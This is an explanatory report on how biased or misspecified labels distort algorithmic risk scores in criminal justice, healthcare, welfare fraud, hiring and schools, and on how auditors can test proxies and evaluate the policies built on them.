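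A developer can calculate a feature's correlation with the label from the data. Its correlation with the target usually rests on an assumption, as the first of the paper's two case studies shows. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted re-arrest from age and number of past arrests, and their complex model added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew who had actually reoffended, so they simulated it, giving each person a probability of

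logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρW)

where W is 1 for an arrest in a heavily policed area and 0 otherwise, and logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. When ρ was negative, meaning that people from those areas offended less than others of the same age and record, the simple model was better at telling future offenders from non-offenders. When ρ was sufficiently positive, the complex model was better. The study doesn't establish which value is right for that county, so it can't settle whether a court there should use location.

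The second case study includes a measure of the target. It uses a synthetic dataset, statistically similar to the original records, that Obermeyer and colleagues released from their care-management audit. Both models predicted next year's costs. The complex model had 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, while the simple model used only the 128 describing current health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then checked which patients went on to have at least three chronic conditions. The simple model found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had. A hospital with no health outcomes to train on could therefore have reduced the harm of the cost label by leaving out past costs.

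Removing inputs that reveal a person's group can also reduce the discrimination caused by biased labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added label bias to several datasets and found that it damaged fairness most where the inputs made it easy to infer a person's group. In two datasets where this was hard, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference.

Leaving out a feature doesn't correct the label. In the two-district example, the simple model still gives its highest scores to people with an arrest last year, 200 in Northside and 100 in Southside.

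### Refused payments as a record of fraud

The Universal Credit fraud model used by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a label problem of this kind. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model scores each request, and staff review the high-risk ones before deciding whether to pay. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in 1.4 million advances in 2024–25.

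The target is fraud, which involves deliberate deception. DWP's transparency record for the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the label only as "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds the details of the training data. The fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025), tests the model by counting a referral as correct if staff refused the advance. A referral would therefore count as correct even if the person refused had made an honest mistake or couldn't produce a document in time.

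DWP has taken sensible steps against other faults. It sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so it learns the outcomes of cases it would otherwise have paid without review. Staff don't see the risk rating or know that the model made the referral, so the rating can't directly influence their decision. Staff refused high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random control sample.

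The assessment also compares groups. In the table, a referral figure of 2 would mean that the model was twice as likely to refer that group's requests as those of the comparison group. The last column gives the same ratio for refusals among the requests the model referred.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
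| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The results for older claimants are bad even if every refused claim was fraudulent. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 far more often, and was wrong about them more often. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected and said it would retrain the model, but still judged that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination".

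The nationality result is harder to interpret. Staff refused referred requests from both groups at about the same rate. If refusals are a reliable record of fraud, the model may have found more fraudulent requests under non-UK nationalities. DWP points out that this wouldn't mean non-UK nationals commit more fraud, since fraudsters lie about who they are. But if staff find foreign documents harder to verify, they may also refuse more honest applicants, and the figures could look the same. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need to separately investigate each request in a sample of refusals.

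The Independent Monitoring Authority (2026), a UK citizens' rights body, visited DWP and accepted its assurance that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. That rules out one explanation for the disparity, but other inputs may be correlated with nationality, and the label may be biased. The care-management algorithm also produced a disparity without using race as an input.

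Outsiders have had little information about DWP's fraud systems. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 freedom of information requests about these systems and found that the department had fully answered seven. The documents it released included an earlier equality analysis, which found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

The model's benefits also look modest. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 refusals. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculates that the refusals amount to less than 0.2 per cent of requests a year, and reports that DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost. The department argues that its wider set of controls prevented much more fraud. It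 has since sent the committee an effectiveness assessment in a letter dated 10 July 2026.

A newer project could further blur the distinction between fraud and error. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check existing Universal Credit claims that may be wrong for any reason. Staff found errors in 20 per cent of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

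Past review results would be a reasonable label for finding incorrect payments. The same score would be a poor measure of fraud, because many incorrect claims may be honest mistakes. DWP told Parliament in a written answer in October that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (*Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

### When the target is something that never happened

In the 1990s, a team that included the computer scientist Rich Caruana built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was death, and there is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. Tal (2023) uses the case in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* to argue that accurate labels are not enough.

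The team's neural network predicted deaths well. Its AUC was 0.86, which means that it would give a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 86 per cent of the time. But a second model, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors said the likely reason was that they knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model might have sent asthma patients home.

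Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect. Tal concludes more broadly that decision makers often want to know about a counterfactual, a situation that did not occur. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all patients received the same care, but hospital records contain only deaths under the care patients actually received. Tal calls this mismatch "target specification bias."

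Tal distinguishes this from label bias, which he defines more narrowly as a gap between the labels and the facts they are meant to record. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A hospital can replace cost with a better measure of illness, but it can't look up what would have happened to an asthmatic patient without intensive care.

Tal argues that developers confuse the label with the thing users want to predict if they defend the pneumonia model by saying that it accurately found patterns in the world as it is, which is all machine learning is supposed to do. The low death rate among asthmatics depended on treatment that the model would lead doctors to withdraw. The defence therefore fails once people use the forecast to decide who gets care, as does Optum's defence of its cost model.

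The same argument applies to the supposed trade-off between accuracy and fairness. If developers raised the model's risk estimates for asthmatics, a standard test would show a loss of accuracy, because the predictions would match the recorded deaths less well. But the estimates would be closer to what doctors wanted to know, and fairer to the patients.

Clinical judgement can also get into a model through its inputs. Consider a hypothetical model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its inputs include whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Doctors order cultures when they already suspect a serious infection:

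doctor's suspicion → blood culture → high score

A sepsis model could be very accurate across all patients and still be of little use, because many of its alerts would be for patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The hospital needs a warning about patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed. An auditor could check for this by evaluating only the scores the model produced before the first culture or antibiotic. The label may also depend on doctors' suspicion, since a patient nobody tests may never be diagnosed.

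Tal proposes an approach based on metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of a second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can produce. Scientists who run atomic clocks estimate how far their own conditions depart from that ideal. For example, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate what the clock's frequency would be at zero density. They then include the remaining uncertainty in the clock's stated accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to similarly define the counterfactual target, estimate how far the labels are from it, and report accuracy with a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

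This is much harder in a hospital, where doctors can't withhold intensive care from asthmatics as an experiment. Developers have to rely on causal assumptions and on clinicians' knowledge of how patients' treatments were chosen. They also have to choose the counterfactual, and "the same care for everyone" is not always the right one. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs two estimates, the risk at home and the risk in hospital. Tal acknowledges that patients, doctors, insurers and administrators may want different targets, and recommends consulting them about what the model should predict.

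## How can a proxy be tested when the intended target cannot be observed?

Obermeyer's team could check scores that predicted health costs against blood tests. A court that wants to predict offending has nothing comparable, because nobody keeps a record of the crimes that police never discover. Employers have the same problem, because they don't see how rejected applicants would have performed. An auditor in this position can't measure a score's error directly, but can still check for faults that no valid score should have.

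### Scoring the same person twice

Several companies sell software that infers a job applicant's personality from a CV or a social media profile. An auditor has no true value to compare the results with, but can still test whether the tools are reliable.

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, tested two tools, Humantic AI and Crystal. They varied details that should make no difference, such as the format of a CV or a LinkedIn address on it, and compared the scores. They did not try to settle whether personality predicts success at work.

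Crystal often gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI persistently linked applicants to other data, often wrongly, so a score could depend on information unrelated to the applicant. Rhea and colleagues concluded that both tools were too unstable to count as valid tests.

A score's repeatability also limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else. Suppose an auditor scores the same applicants twice and the two sets of scores have a correlation of *r*. In classical test theory, if the errors in the two runs are independent and equally large, the score's correlation with any other quantity can't exceed √*r*. A personality tool with an *r* of 0.5 could therefore have a correlation of at most 0.71 with job performance, even if personality completely determined performance.

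Checking only the correlation can miss a serious fault. If every applicant scored ten points higher in plain text than as a PDF, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly. An applicant to the call centre could still clear the cut-off of 40 in one format and miss it in the other, so the auditor should also compare the average scores for the two formats.

Some faults make scores more repeatable. If a tool attaches the wrong LinkedIn profile to an applicant, the applicant's scores may be very stable because the tool keeps using that same profile.

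The two tools may have changed since the audit, but the team published open-source code so that others could repeat it. Such products are still in demand. On Crystal's page for human resources staff, one customer praises the "x-ray vision" that Crystal provides from a LinkedIn profile. According to Pringle's *Eventbrite’s CEO is using AI to analyze personality compatibility with colleagues* (2025), the chief executive of the ticketing company uses AI personality analysis to help decide whom to hire and promote. In November 2026 the start-up millionways launched a model that builds psychological profiles from interview transcripts and emails. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which word categories explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in psychological measures, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22.

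Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, found unstable scores outside personality tools too. It tested two recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI also scored higher than CVs written by people, although the AI versions lacked obvious information.

### Comparing several proxies

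An auditor may have several imperfect records of the same construct, such as a patient's costs, emergency visits and diagnoses. If these records have different faults but all lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion probably doesn't depend on any one fault. If the conclusions differ, the choice of label matters, but the difference doesn't show which label is best.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method for choosing a label using a small sample. It is based on the idea that a good label should pick out similar patients in each group. If "high cost" means severe illness among Black patients and moderate illness among White patients, the two groups' high-cost patients will have different patterns in their records.

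To compare candidate labels with AEquity, an analyst trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error changes as the network is trained on more patients' records. AEquity uses the curvature of this learning curve to calculate a number for each group and label, expressed as the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size. A higher number means that the group's records are harder to learn from. The analyst favours the label for which this number differs least between groups.

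Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to the health-cost case with 1,024 patients, half Black and half White. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the racial difference was 0.47 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The scale is logarithmic, so this means one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant (interval −0.04 to 0.16). The results therefore supported using active chronic conditions as the label, as the 2019 audit had. Among low-risk patients, however, the differences were significant for all three candidate labels.

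This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which label was better. The method's central assumption could also fail. For example, an illness may take different forms in men and women, in which case an accurate diagnosis would pick out dissimilar patients. A label may also appear equally learnable for two groups while being wrong for both.

Another experiment shows why similarity between groups shouldn't decide the target. Gulamali and colleagues used 47,261 records from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a US study that combines interviews with medical tests. The difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 when the label was death within one year and 0.60 when it was death within five years, so the researchers chose five years. But a doctor deciding whether a patient needs urgent care would have little use for a five-year forecast, even if the difference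 between the groups was smaller.

The reported values in that experiment are also hard to reconcile with the method. Gulamali and colleagues say the combined group scored higher than either race alone, and they treat this as a reason to collect more data from one group. Yet they report 7.00 for the combined group, 7.00 for White participants and 6.6 for Black participants. Their published procedure prioritizes the group with the higher value, but they prioritized Black participants, whose value was lower. The resulting model had a smaller racial gap in AUC, but that doesn't show that the AEquity values were the right basis for that choice.

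AEquity had mixed results when the team used it to decide whose chest X-rays to collect. With one model, the racial gap in AUC shrank by 29 to 96.5 per cent, depending on the diagnosis. In the case of the 29 per cent reduction, AUC fell for both groups, from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. With a larger model, the biggest gap, for collapsed lungs, only narrowed from 0.074 to 0.070. The team did not check the X-ray labels for bias because it had no better labels to compare them with. If AEquity flags every available label, someone has to create a better one.

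### Assuming a range of errors

Sometimes an auditor has only one proxy but knows roughly how it goes wrong. Let *p* be the true rate of an outcome in a group. The label's true-positive rate, *t*, is the share of people with the outcome whom the label records as having it. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of people without the outcome whom the label wrongly records as having it. The observed rate is then

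observed rate = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Dividing by the arrest rate, as in the example of Northside and Southside, is the special case in which *f* is zero.

Suppose police re-arrest 30 per cent of defendants who score 7 in each of two groups. The score appears perfectly calibrated across the groups. But if police catch 60 per cent of reoffenders in one group and 45 per cent in the other, and wrongly arrest 2 per cent of those who do not reoffend in both, the true reoffending rates are about 48 and 65 per cent respectively. The table gives the true rates under other assumptions.

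| Reoffenders whom police arrest | No wrongful arrests | 2% of others arrested | 5% of others arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 38% | 36% |
| 60% | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| 45% | 67% | 65% | 63% |

Filling in such a table is a simple sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies an unknown quantity to see whether the conclusion still holds. Here the share of reoffenders who escape arrest matters much more than wrongful arrests do. Some assumptions are impossible. For example, if police caught only 25 per cent of reoffenders and never arrested anyone who hadn't reoffended, they couldn't have re-arrested 30 per cent of the group.

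The correction works for groups, so it can't identify which individuals reoffended. It also assumes that the two error rates are the same for everyone in the calculation. That could easily be wrong if police watch people with long records more closely, since those people also tend to have high scores.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) avoids this assumption in re-examining COMPAS, a commercial score used in Broward County, Florida, to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Critics of that analysis replied that the score was well calibrated for both groups. Both sides used re-arrest as the measure of reoffending.

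For simplicity, the researchers assumed that there were no wrongful arrests and that re-arrest was an accurate record of reoffending among Black defendants. They supposed that a share α of all white defendants had reoffended without being caught. They calculated results for every way of distributing these people among the scores, rather than guessing who they were.

The range can be wide. Suppose that police re-arrested 400 of 1,000 white defendants. In the COMPAS data, 48 per cent of re-arrested white defendants had low scores, which would be 192 people here. If α is 0.12, there are also 120 hidden reoffenders. The share of reoffenders with low scores would fall to 37 per cent (192 out of 520) if all 120 had high scores, and rise to 60 per cent (312 out of 520) if they all had low scores.

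An α of 0.12 is also the value at which white defendants would reoffend as often as Black defendants in the data. When the reoffending rates were equal, the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates were even larger for most placements of the hidden reoffenders. This casts doubt on the argument, sometimes made, that the gaps are a side effect of different re-arrest rates.

The calibration result was also fragile. An α of 0.07 was enough for COMPAS to fail a standard calibration test however the hidden reoffenders were distributed, and 0.04 was enough for some distributions. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders with a score of 8 would have reversed the result. To rule out such extreme concentrations, the researchers then allowed at most 10 per cent of reoffenders at any score to be hidden, but 30 hidden reoffenders would still have been enough to reverse the result.

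Small errors in arrest data can also make a fair score look biased. The researchers built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing records and tested it on 55,031 offenders. Compared with re-arrests, it appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. But if 1,001 white reoffenders had escaped arrest, 6.9 per cent of the white total, the model could have been well calibrated for reoffending, and adjusting it to match re-arrests would then have made it worse.

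These calculations show how much error would change a conclusion, so the auditor needs outside evidence on how much error is likely. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for violent crime. It covers about 3.5 million incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The table shows how often police made an arrest.

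| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Police were more likely to arrest white offenders for robbery and assault, which is the opposite of the pattern for drug offences. It also conflicts with the assumption in the COMPAS analysis that offending was more often hidden among white defendants. An auditor therefore can't assume that the bias runs in the same direction for every crime. Arrest rates also differ widely between offences. Police made no arrest in nearly three quarters of the rapes they knew about, so a model trained on re-arrest could severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

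Much of the racial difference in arrest rates came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made arrests in 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, police made arrests in 54 per cent, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within each area, but half of the state's incidents with Black offenders were in Memphis. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

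They also tried to isolate the effect of race with statistical models, but the estimate changed size and even direction depending on which incidents they included. Using a single arrest rate from such a model in the correction is therefore risky. The incident data also exclude crimes that nobody reported, and some police forces may not have submitted cases without an arrest. An auditor should therefore try a range of arrest rates for each offence and place.

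### Testing for the wrong outcome

Coston proposes a test that, unlike a correction, doesn't require the auditor to assume anything about how the label and the target are related. The auditor chooses one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the target, and an impermissible proxy, which the score should not be measuring. For a law school, these might be grades and race. If the score predicts race at least as well as it predicts grades, its makers have not established discriminant validity.

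The auditor first calibrates the score separately for each outcome, using a method called Platt scaling. It fits a curve to separate data that converts a raw score, *s*, into a probability:

P(outcome | *s*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*As* + *B*))

*A* and *B* differ for each outcome, so the same applicant might have a 60 per cent chance of above-median grades and a 95 per cent chance of being white. The auditor then calculates each forecast's log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An 80 per cent forecast has a loss of 0.22 if the outcome occurs and 1.61 if it doesn't.

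With a single permissible proxy, the auditor subtracts its loss from the loss on the impermissible proxy for each person:

Δᵢ = lossᵢ(impermissible) − lossᵢ(permissible)

Positive differences are favorable because they mean the score predicted the permissible outcome better. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size, then checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

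When there are several permissible proxies, the auditor ranks the losses within each person instead. With three permissible outcomes, the impermissible one can rank from 1 (best predicted) to 4 (worst predicted), and its average rank would be 2.5 if the outcomes were interchangeable. The auditor repeatedly shuffles each person's losses between the outcomes to see how often chance produces an average rank at least as high as the real one.

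Running several tests makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so Coston uses Holm's correction. The auditor orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests and an overall error limit of 5 per cent, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/4, the next no more than 0.05/3, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its limit, that test and all the remaining ones fail.

#### Law-school grades and COMPAS

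Coston tested three models of law-school success using past applicants' records. Each model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. One was a standard logistic regression. The other two used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to recover race or gender and the first learns to prevent it. The table gives the AUC of the standard model and the race-adversary model for five outcomes.

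| Outcome | Standard model | Trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Cumulative grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The standard model passed the test for gender, with a p-value near 0, but not for race, where the p-value was near 1. Race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91 per cent of people. The gender-adversary model also passed for gender, and the race-adversary model also did not pass for race.

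For COMPAS, Coston used re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy but stressed that it is a poor one. The impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. The p-value was near 1 for age and 0.0255 for race. The race value was just above Holm's threshold of 0.025 for the smaller of two p-values, so COMPAS passed neither test. If Coston had tested only race, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed. The paper's appendix conflicts with the main text, listing the race result as a pass with a p-value near 0.

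Coston treats anything short of a pass as inconclusive. The score may predict the impermissible proxy just as well as the permissible one, or the auditor may have too little data to detect a difference. So the test did not prove that COMPAS measures race. A pass has limits too. It would not make re-arrest a good record of offending, and Coston's COMPAS data exclude defendants who remained in detention and so had no opportunity to reoffend.

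The p-values near 1 need a different explanation from the borderline one. In a one-sided test, a value near 1 means the differences point strongly in the wrong direction, so more data is unlikely to produce a pass. Either these scores predict race and age remarkably well, or something else makes those outcomes look easy to predict.

### Common and rare outcomes look easy to predict

Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about individual applicants except that 93 per cent of them are white, as in Coston's law-school data. Giving everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white produces an average log loss of about 0.25. For above-median grades, the best constant forecast is 50 per cent, with a loss of 0.69. In general, if a share π of people have the outcome, the loss of the best constant forecast is

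H(π) = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π)

A calibrated score starts from this value and reduces it by the amount of information the score provides about the outcome. Race therefore has an advantage of 0.44 over grades even without a score. The next table compares such advantages with the average gaps Coston reports for the one-proxy version of the test. A positive gap means the loss was lower for the impermissible outcome.

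| Comparison | Gap from prevalence alone | Gap Coston reports |
|---|---|---|
| Race against first-year grades, law school | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Under 25 against re-arrest, COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Black against re-arrest, COMPAS | about 0 | −0.03 |

The COMPAS rows use an assumed re-arrest rate of about 45 per cent. With that rate, Coston's published accuracy figures imply that about 21 per cent of defendants were under 25 and 51 per cent were Black.

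Differences in prevalence can account for nearly 90% of the law-school gap. For age in COMPAS, they can account for more than the whole gap, so the score reduced the loss for re-arrest more than the loss for age. The failure on age is therefore no evidence that COMPAS mainly identifies young defendants. The race comparison in COMPAS is much fairer because the two outcomes are almost equally common.

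Ranking the losses within each person doesn't solve the problem. With a useless score, every white applicant would have a loss of 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades, so race would appear better predicted than grades for 93 per cent of people. Coston found that race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent, which is close to that figure.

AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, because it compares people who have the outcome with people who don't, however many there are of each. By AUC, the standard law-school model still has a serious problem, because it predicts race (0.89) much better than first-year grades (0.63). The case against the race-adversary model is much weaker, since its AUC for race was 0.64, about the same as for passing the bar. COMPAS had nearly the same AUC for re-arrest (0.70) and age (0.69). That is still a reason to ask how much the score adds to a defendant's age, but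 it is very different from a p-value near 1.

Calibrating each outcome separately removes only some of the distortion caused by differences in base rates, although Coston argues that it prevents this distortion. Calibration gives each forecast the right average. Without it, the law-school model passed the race test simply because its forecasts centred on 50 per cent, far from the actual share of white applicants. However, calibration does not change the difference in H(π).

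The appendices don't resolve this either. Coston repeated the tests with the Brier score, the squared error of a forecast, and reached the same verdicts. But the Brier score also depends on prevalence. A constant forecast scores 0.07 for race and 0.25 for grades, a gap of about 0.18, close to the 0.19 Coston reports. In another check, Coston treated cumulative grades as impermissible, and the model correctly failed. But both outcomes in that check were about equally common, so it couldn't have exposed the problem.

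The clearest evidence comes from an appendix test on family income. About 8 per cent of applicants were in the top income category, and the model could barely identify them, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.65 for grades. The model still failed the test, with a p-value near 1, because its loss was lower for income than for grades for 92 per cent of people, the same as the share of applicants outside the top category. Its loss on income was low for these people because so few applicants were in the top category that predicting a low probability for everyone was usually accurate.

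The choice of categories can therefore also determine the test's result. If an auditor split defendants at their median age instead of at 25, age would lose its advantage. A vendor could exploit the same weakness by choosing "graduated in the top 5 per cent" as the permissible outcome. A constant forecast of that outcome has a loss of 0.20, lower than the 0.25 for race, so even a useless score could pass with enough data. Coston's limit on false passes applies to differences in loss, so it wouldn't prevent this.

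The idea of testing a score against an outcome it should not predict is still useful, and the flaw looks fixable. An auditor could weight the evaluation data so that each outcome is equally common, then calibrate and compare losses. The auditor could also compare the AUCs directly, using a statistical test that accounts for both coming from the same people. Either way, the auditor should rerun the family-income check, which a score with so little information about income ought to pass.

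## What happens once people act on the score?

A score can measure the right thing accurately and still do little good. In a hypothetical school district, 100 of 1,000 students will drop out unless someone helps them. The district flags the 200 students with the highest risk scores for mentoring, including 70 of the 100 future dropouts. The mentors have time for only half of the flagged students and take them in no particular order, so about 35 future dropouts get a place. Counsellors think some flags are mistaken and ignore one in five, which leaves 28. Mentoring keeps one in five of those students in school, so the district prevents between five and six of the 70 dropouts it flagged.

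The district could lower the threshold and flag more students, but it would have no more mentors. If a better model put 80 future dropouts among the 200, the district would prevent 6.4 dropouts instead of 5.6. If it doubled the number of mentors instead, it would prevent 11.2. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar theoretical result, that when help is very scarce, adding more of it usually does more good than targeting it better.

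### Evaluating a prediction and evaluating a policy

Liu and colleagues argue that an organisation changes its policy when it starts using a score, and that accuracy is not a test of a policy. An auditor can check the score's accuracy against recorded outcomes, but evaluating the policy requires comparing what happens to people when the organisation uses the score with what would happen if it did not. The alternative might be staff judgement, a waiting list or a simple eligibility rule, and using the score may work better than one of these but not another.

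The difference also affects whom to help. Let X be what the district knows about a student, Y(0) the outcome without a mentor and Y(1) the outcome with one, where 1 means dropping out and 0 means graduating. The district could choose students by risk or by benefit:

by risk: help if E[Y(0) | X] > t

by benefit: help if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

Suppose one student has an 80 per cent chance of dropping out without a mentor and a 78 per cent chance with one. Another has a 40 per cent chance without a mentor and a 20 per cent chance with one. If a district uses a risk score to assign its only available mentor, the first student gets the mentor even if the score is perfectly calibrated, although the second would benefit ten times as much. The district may still have good reasons to put the greatest need first. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody observes the same student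 both with and without a mentor. Liu and colleagues want organisations to choose openly between prioritising by risk and by benefit, but don't insist on either.

Ordinary risk models, like the pneumonia model, often estimate neither quantity, because some people in the past data received help. Their predictions can therefore become inaccurate when a programme ends or expands.

When staff see a score and then decide for themselves, the effect of showing it is roughly

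effect on outcomes = share of decisions changed × average effect of a changed decision

Suppose a score affects outcomes only through the decisions it informs. If it changes 3 per cent of decisions, and each change lowers the risk of harm by 10 percentage points, the average risk falls by 0.3 percentage points. The score's accuracy then matters only because it affects which decisions change.

### How auditors study the use of a score

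The easiest evidence to collect is a decision log, which records the score staff saw, what they decided, their reasons and what happened next. An auditor might learn from the log that recruiters at the call centre never interview anyone who scores below 50, although the official cut-off is 40. Agreement is harder to interpret, because recruiters who agree with the score 90 per cent of the time may be deferring to it or may have reached the same view on their own. The log is much more informative if staff enter a provisional decision before they see the score.

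Liu and colleagues warn against auditing logs by counting every override that turned out badly as a mistake, because outcomes are partly chance. If a recruiter has good grounds to think an applicant has a 70 per cent chance of doing well, hiring that person is sensible, even though three in ten such hires will fail.

To estimate the effects of acting on a score, auditors need to compare people who are alike except in how the organisation used the score. They can look just above and just below a threshold. If a company interviews applicants who score 40 but not those who score 39, the two groups are probably very similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the interview. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It estimates the effect only for people near the threshold, and it can't show whether the company would do better with no score at all. It also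 fails if people on either side differ in other ways, which can happen when a score moves in jumps because its inputs are simple counts or yes-or-no answers.

In a natural experiment, something outside the auditor's control changes who gets a score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found one in a large US county, where a technical constraint meant that child protection staff could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Their data cover about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The comparison is fair only if nothing else began to affect mornings and afternoons differently.

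Researchers can also study how people use a score by comparing decisions before and after a new law. In June 2011, Kentucky told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail unless they gave a reason not to. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Albright of cases before and after the change. Judges became more lenient overall, but White defendants' short-term gains were 30 per cent larger than Black defendants' at low risk and 62 per cent larger at moderate risk. An audit of the score alone would not have detected this disparity, which arose from how judges responded to the score. Researchers making such a comparison can still mistake some other change in the courts for an effect of the law.

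Randomisation avoids most of these problems. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers calculated a pretrial risk score for every case over 30 months and randomly chose whether to show it to the judge. Showing the score made little difference to judges' decisions overall, or to what defendants did afterwards, though judges became more lenient towards women.

A trial that finds no effect on outcomes may have been too small to detect one. If 20 per cent of cases end in harm, a trial would need about 280,000 cases in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall of 0.3 percentage points in the earlier example. Randomising by case can also hide an effect, because a judge who sees scores in half of all cases may start to think differently about the other half, which would make the two arms more alike. And a trial measures the effect only under the conditions at the time. Liu and colleagues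 mention a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, because the same few staff had to serve more patients and responded more slowly.

In a live pilot, an organisation uses the system on real cases for a limited period. This can expose problems that don't show up in old data, such as a change in who applies or a step that staff skip. Without a randomised comparison group, a pilot can't establish that the new process is better than the old one. Pilots can also be too small to show whether the system is biased. If it wrongly flagged 14 per cent of 300 honest women and 10 per cent of 300 honest men, for example, the gap could easily be due to chance.

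### Wisconsin's accurate warnings

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year it estimates how likely each public school student in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income, race and facts about the school. Counsellors mainly use the results to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommends starting with students in the high-risk category but doesn't require it.

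Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system with data on more than 200,000 students. The system sorted students well, with nearly 97 per cent of those in the low-risk category graduating on time, compared with about 90 per cent across the state and 70 per cent in the high-risk category. Still, most students who received the most serious warning graduated on time.

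To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the thresholds between risk categories. Their best estimate is that a higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12 per cent. The results were no more conclusive when they looked only at schools that actively used the system.

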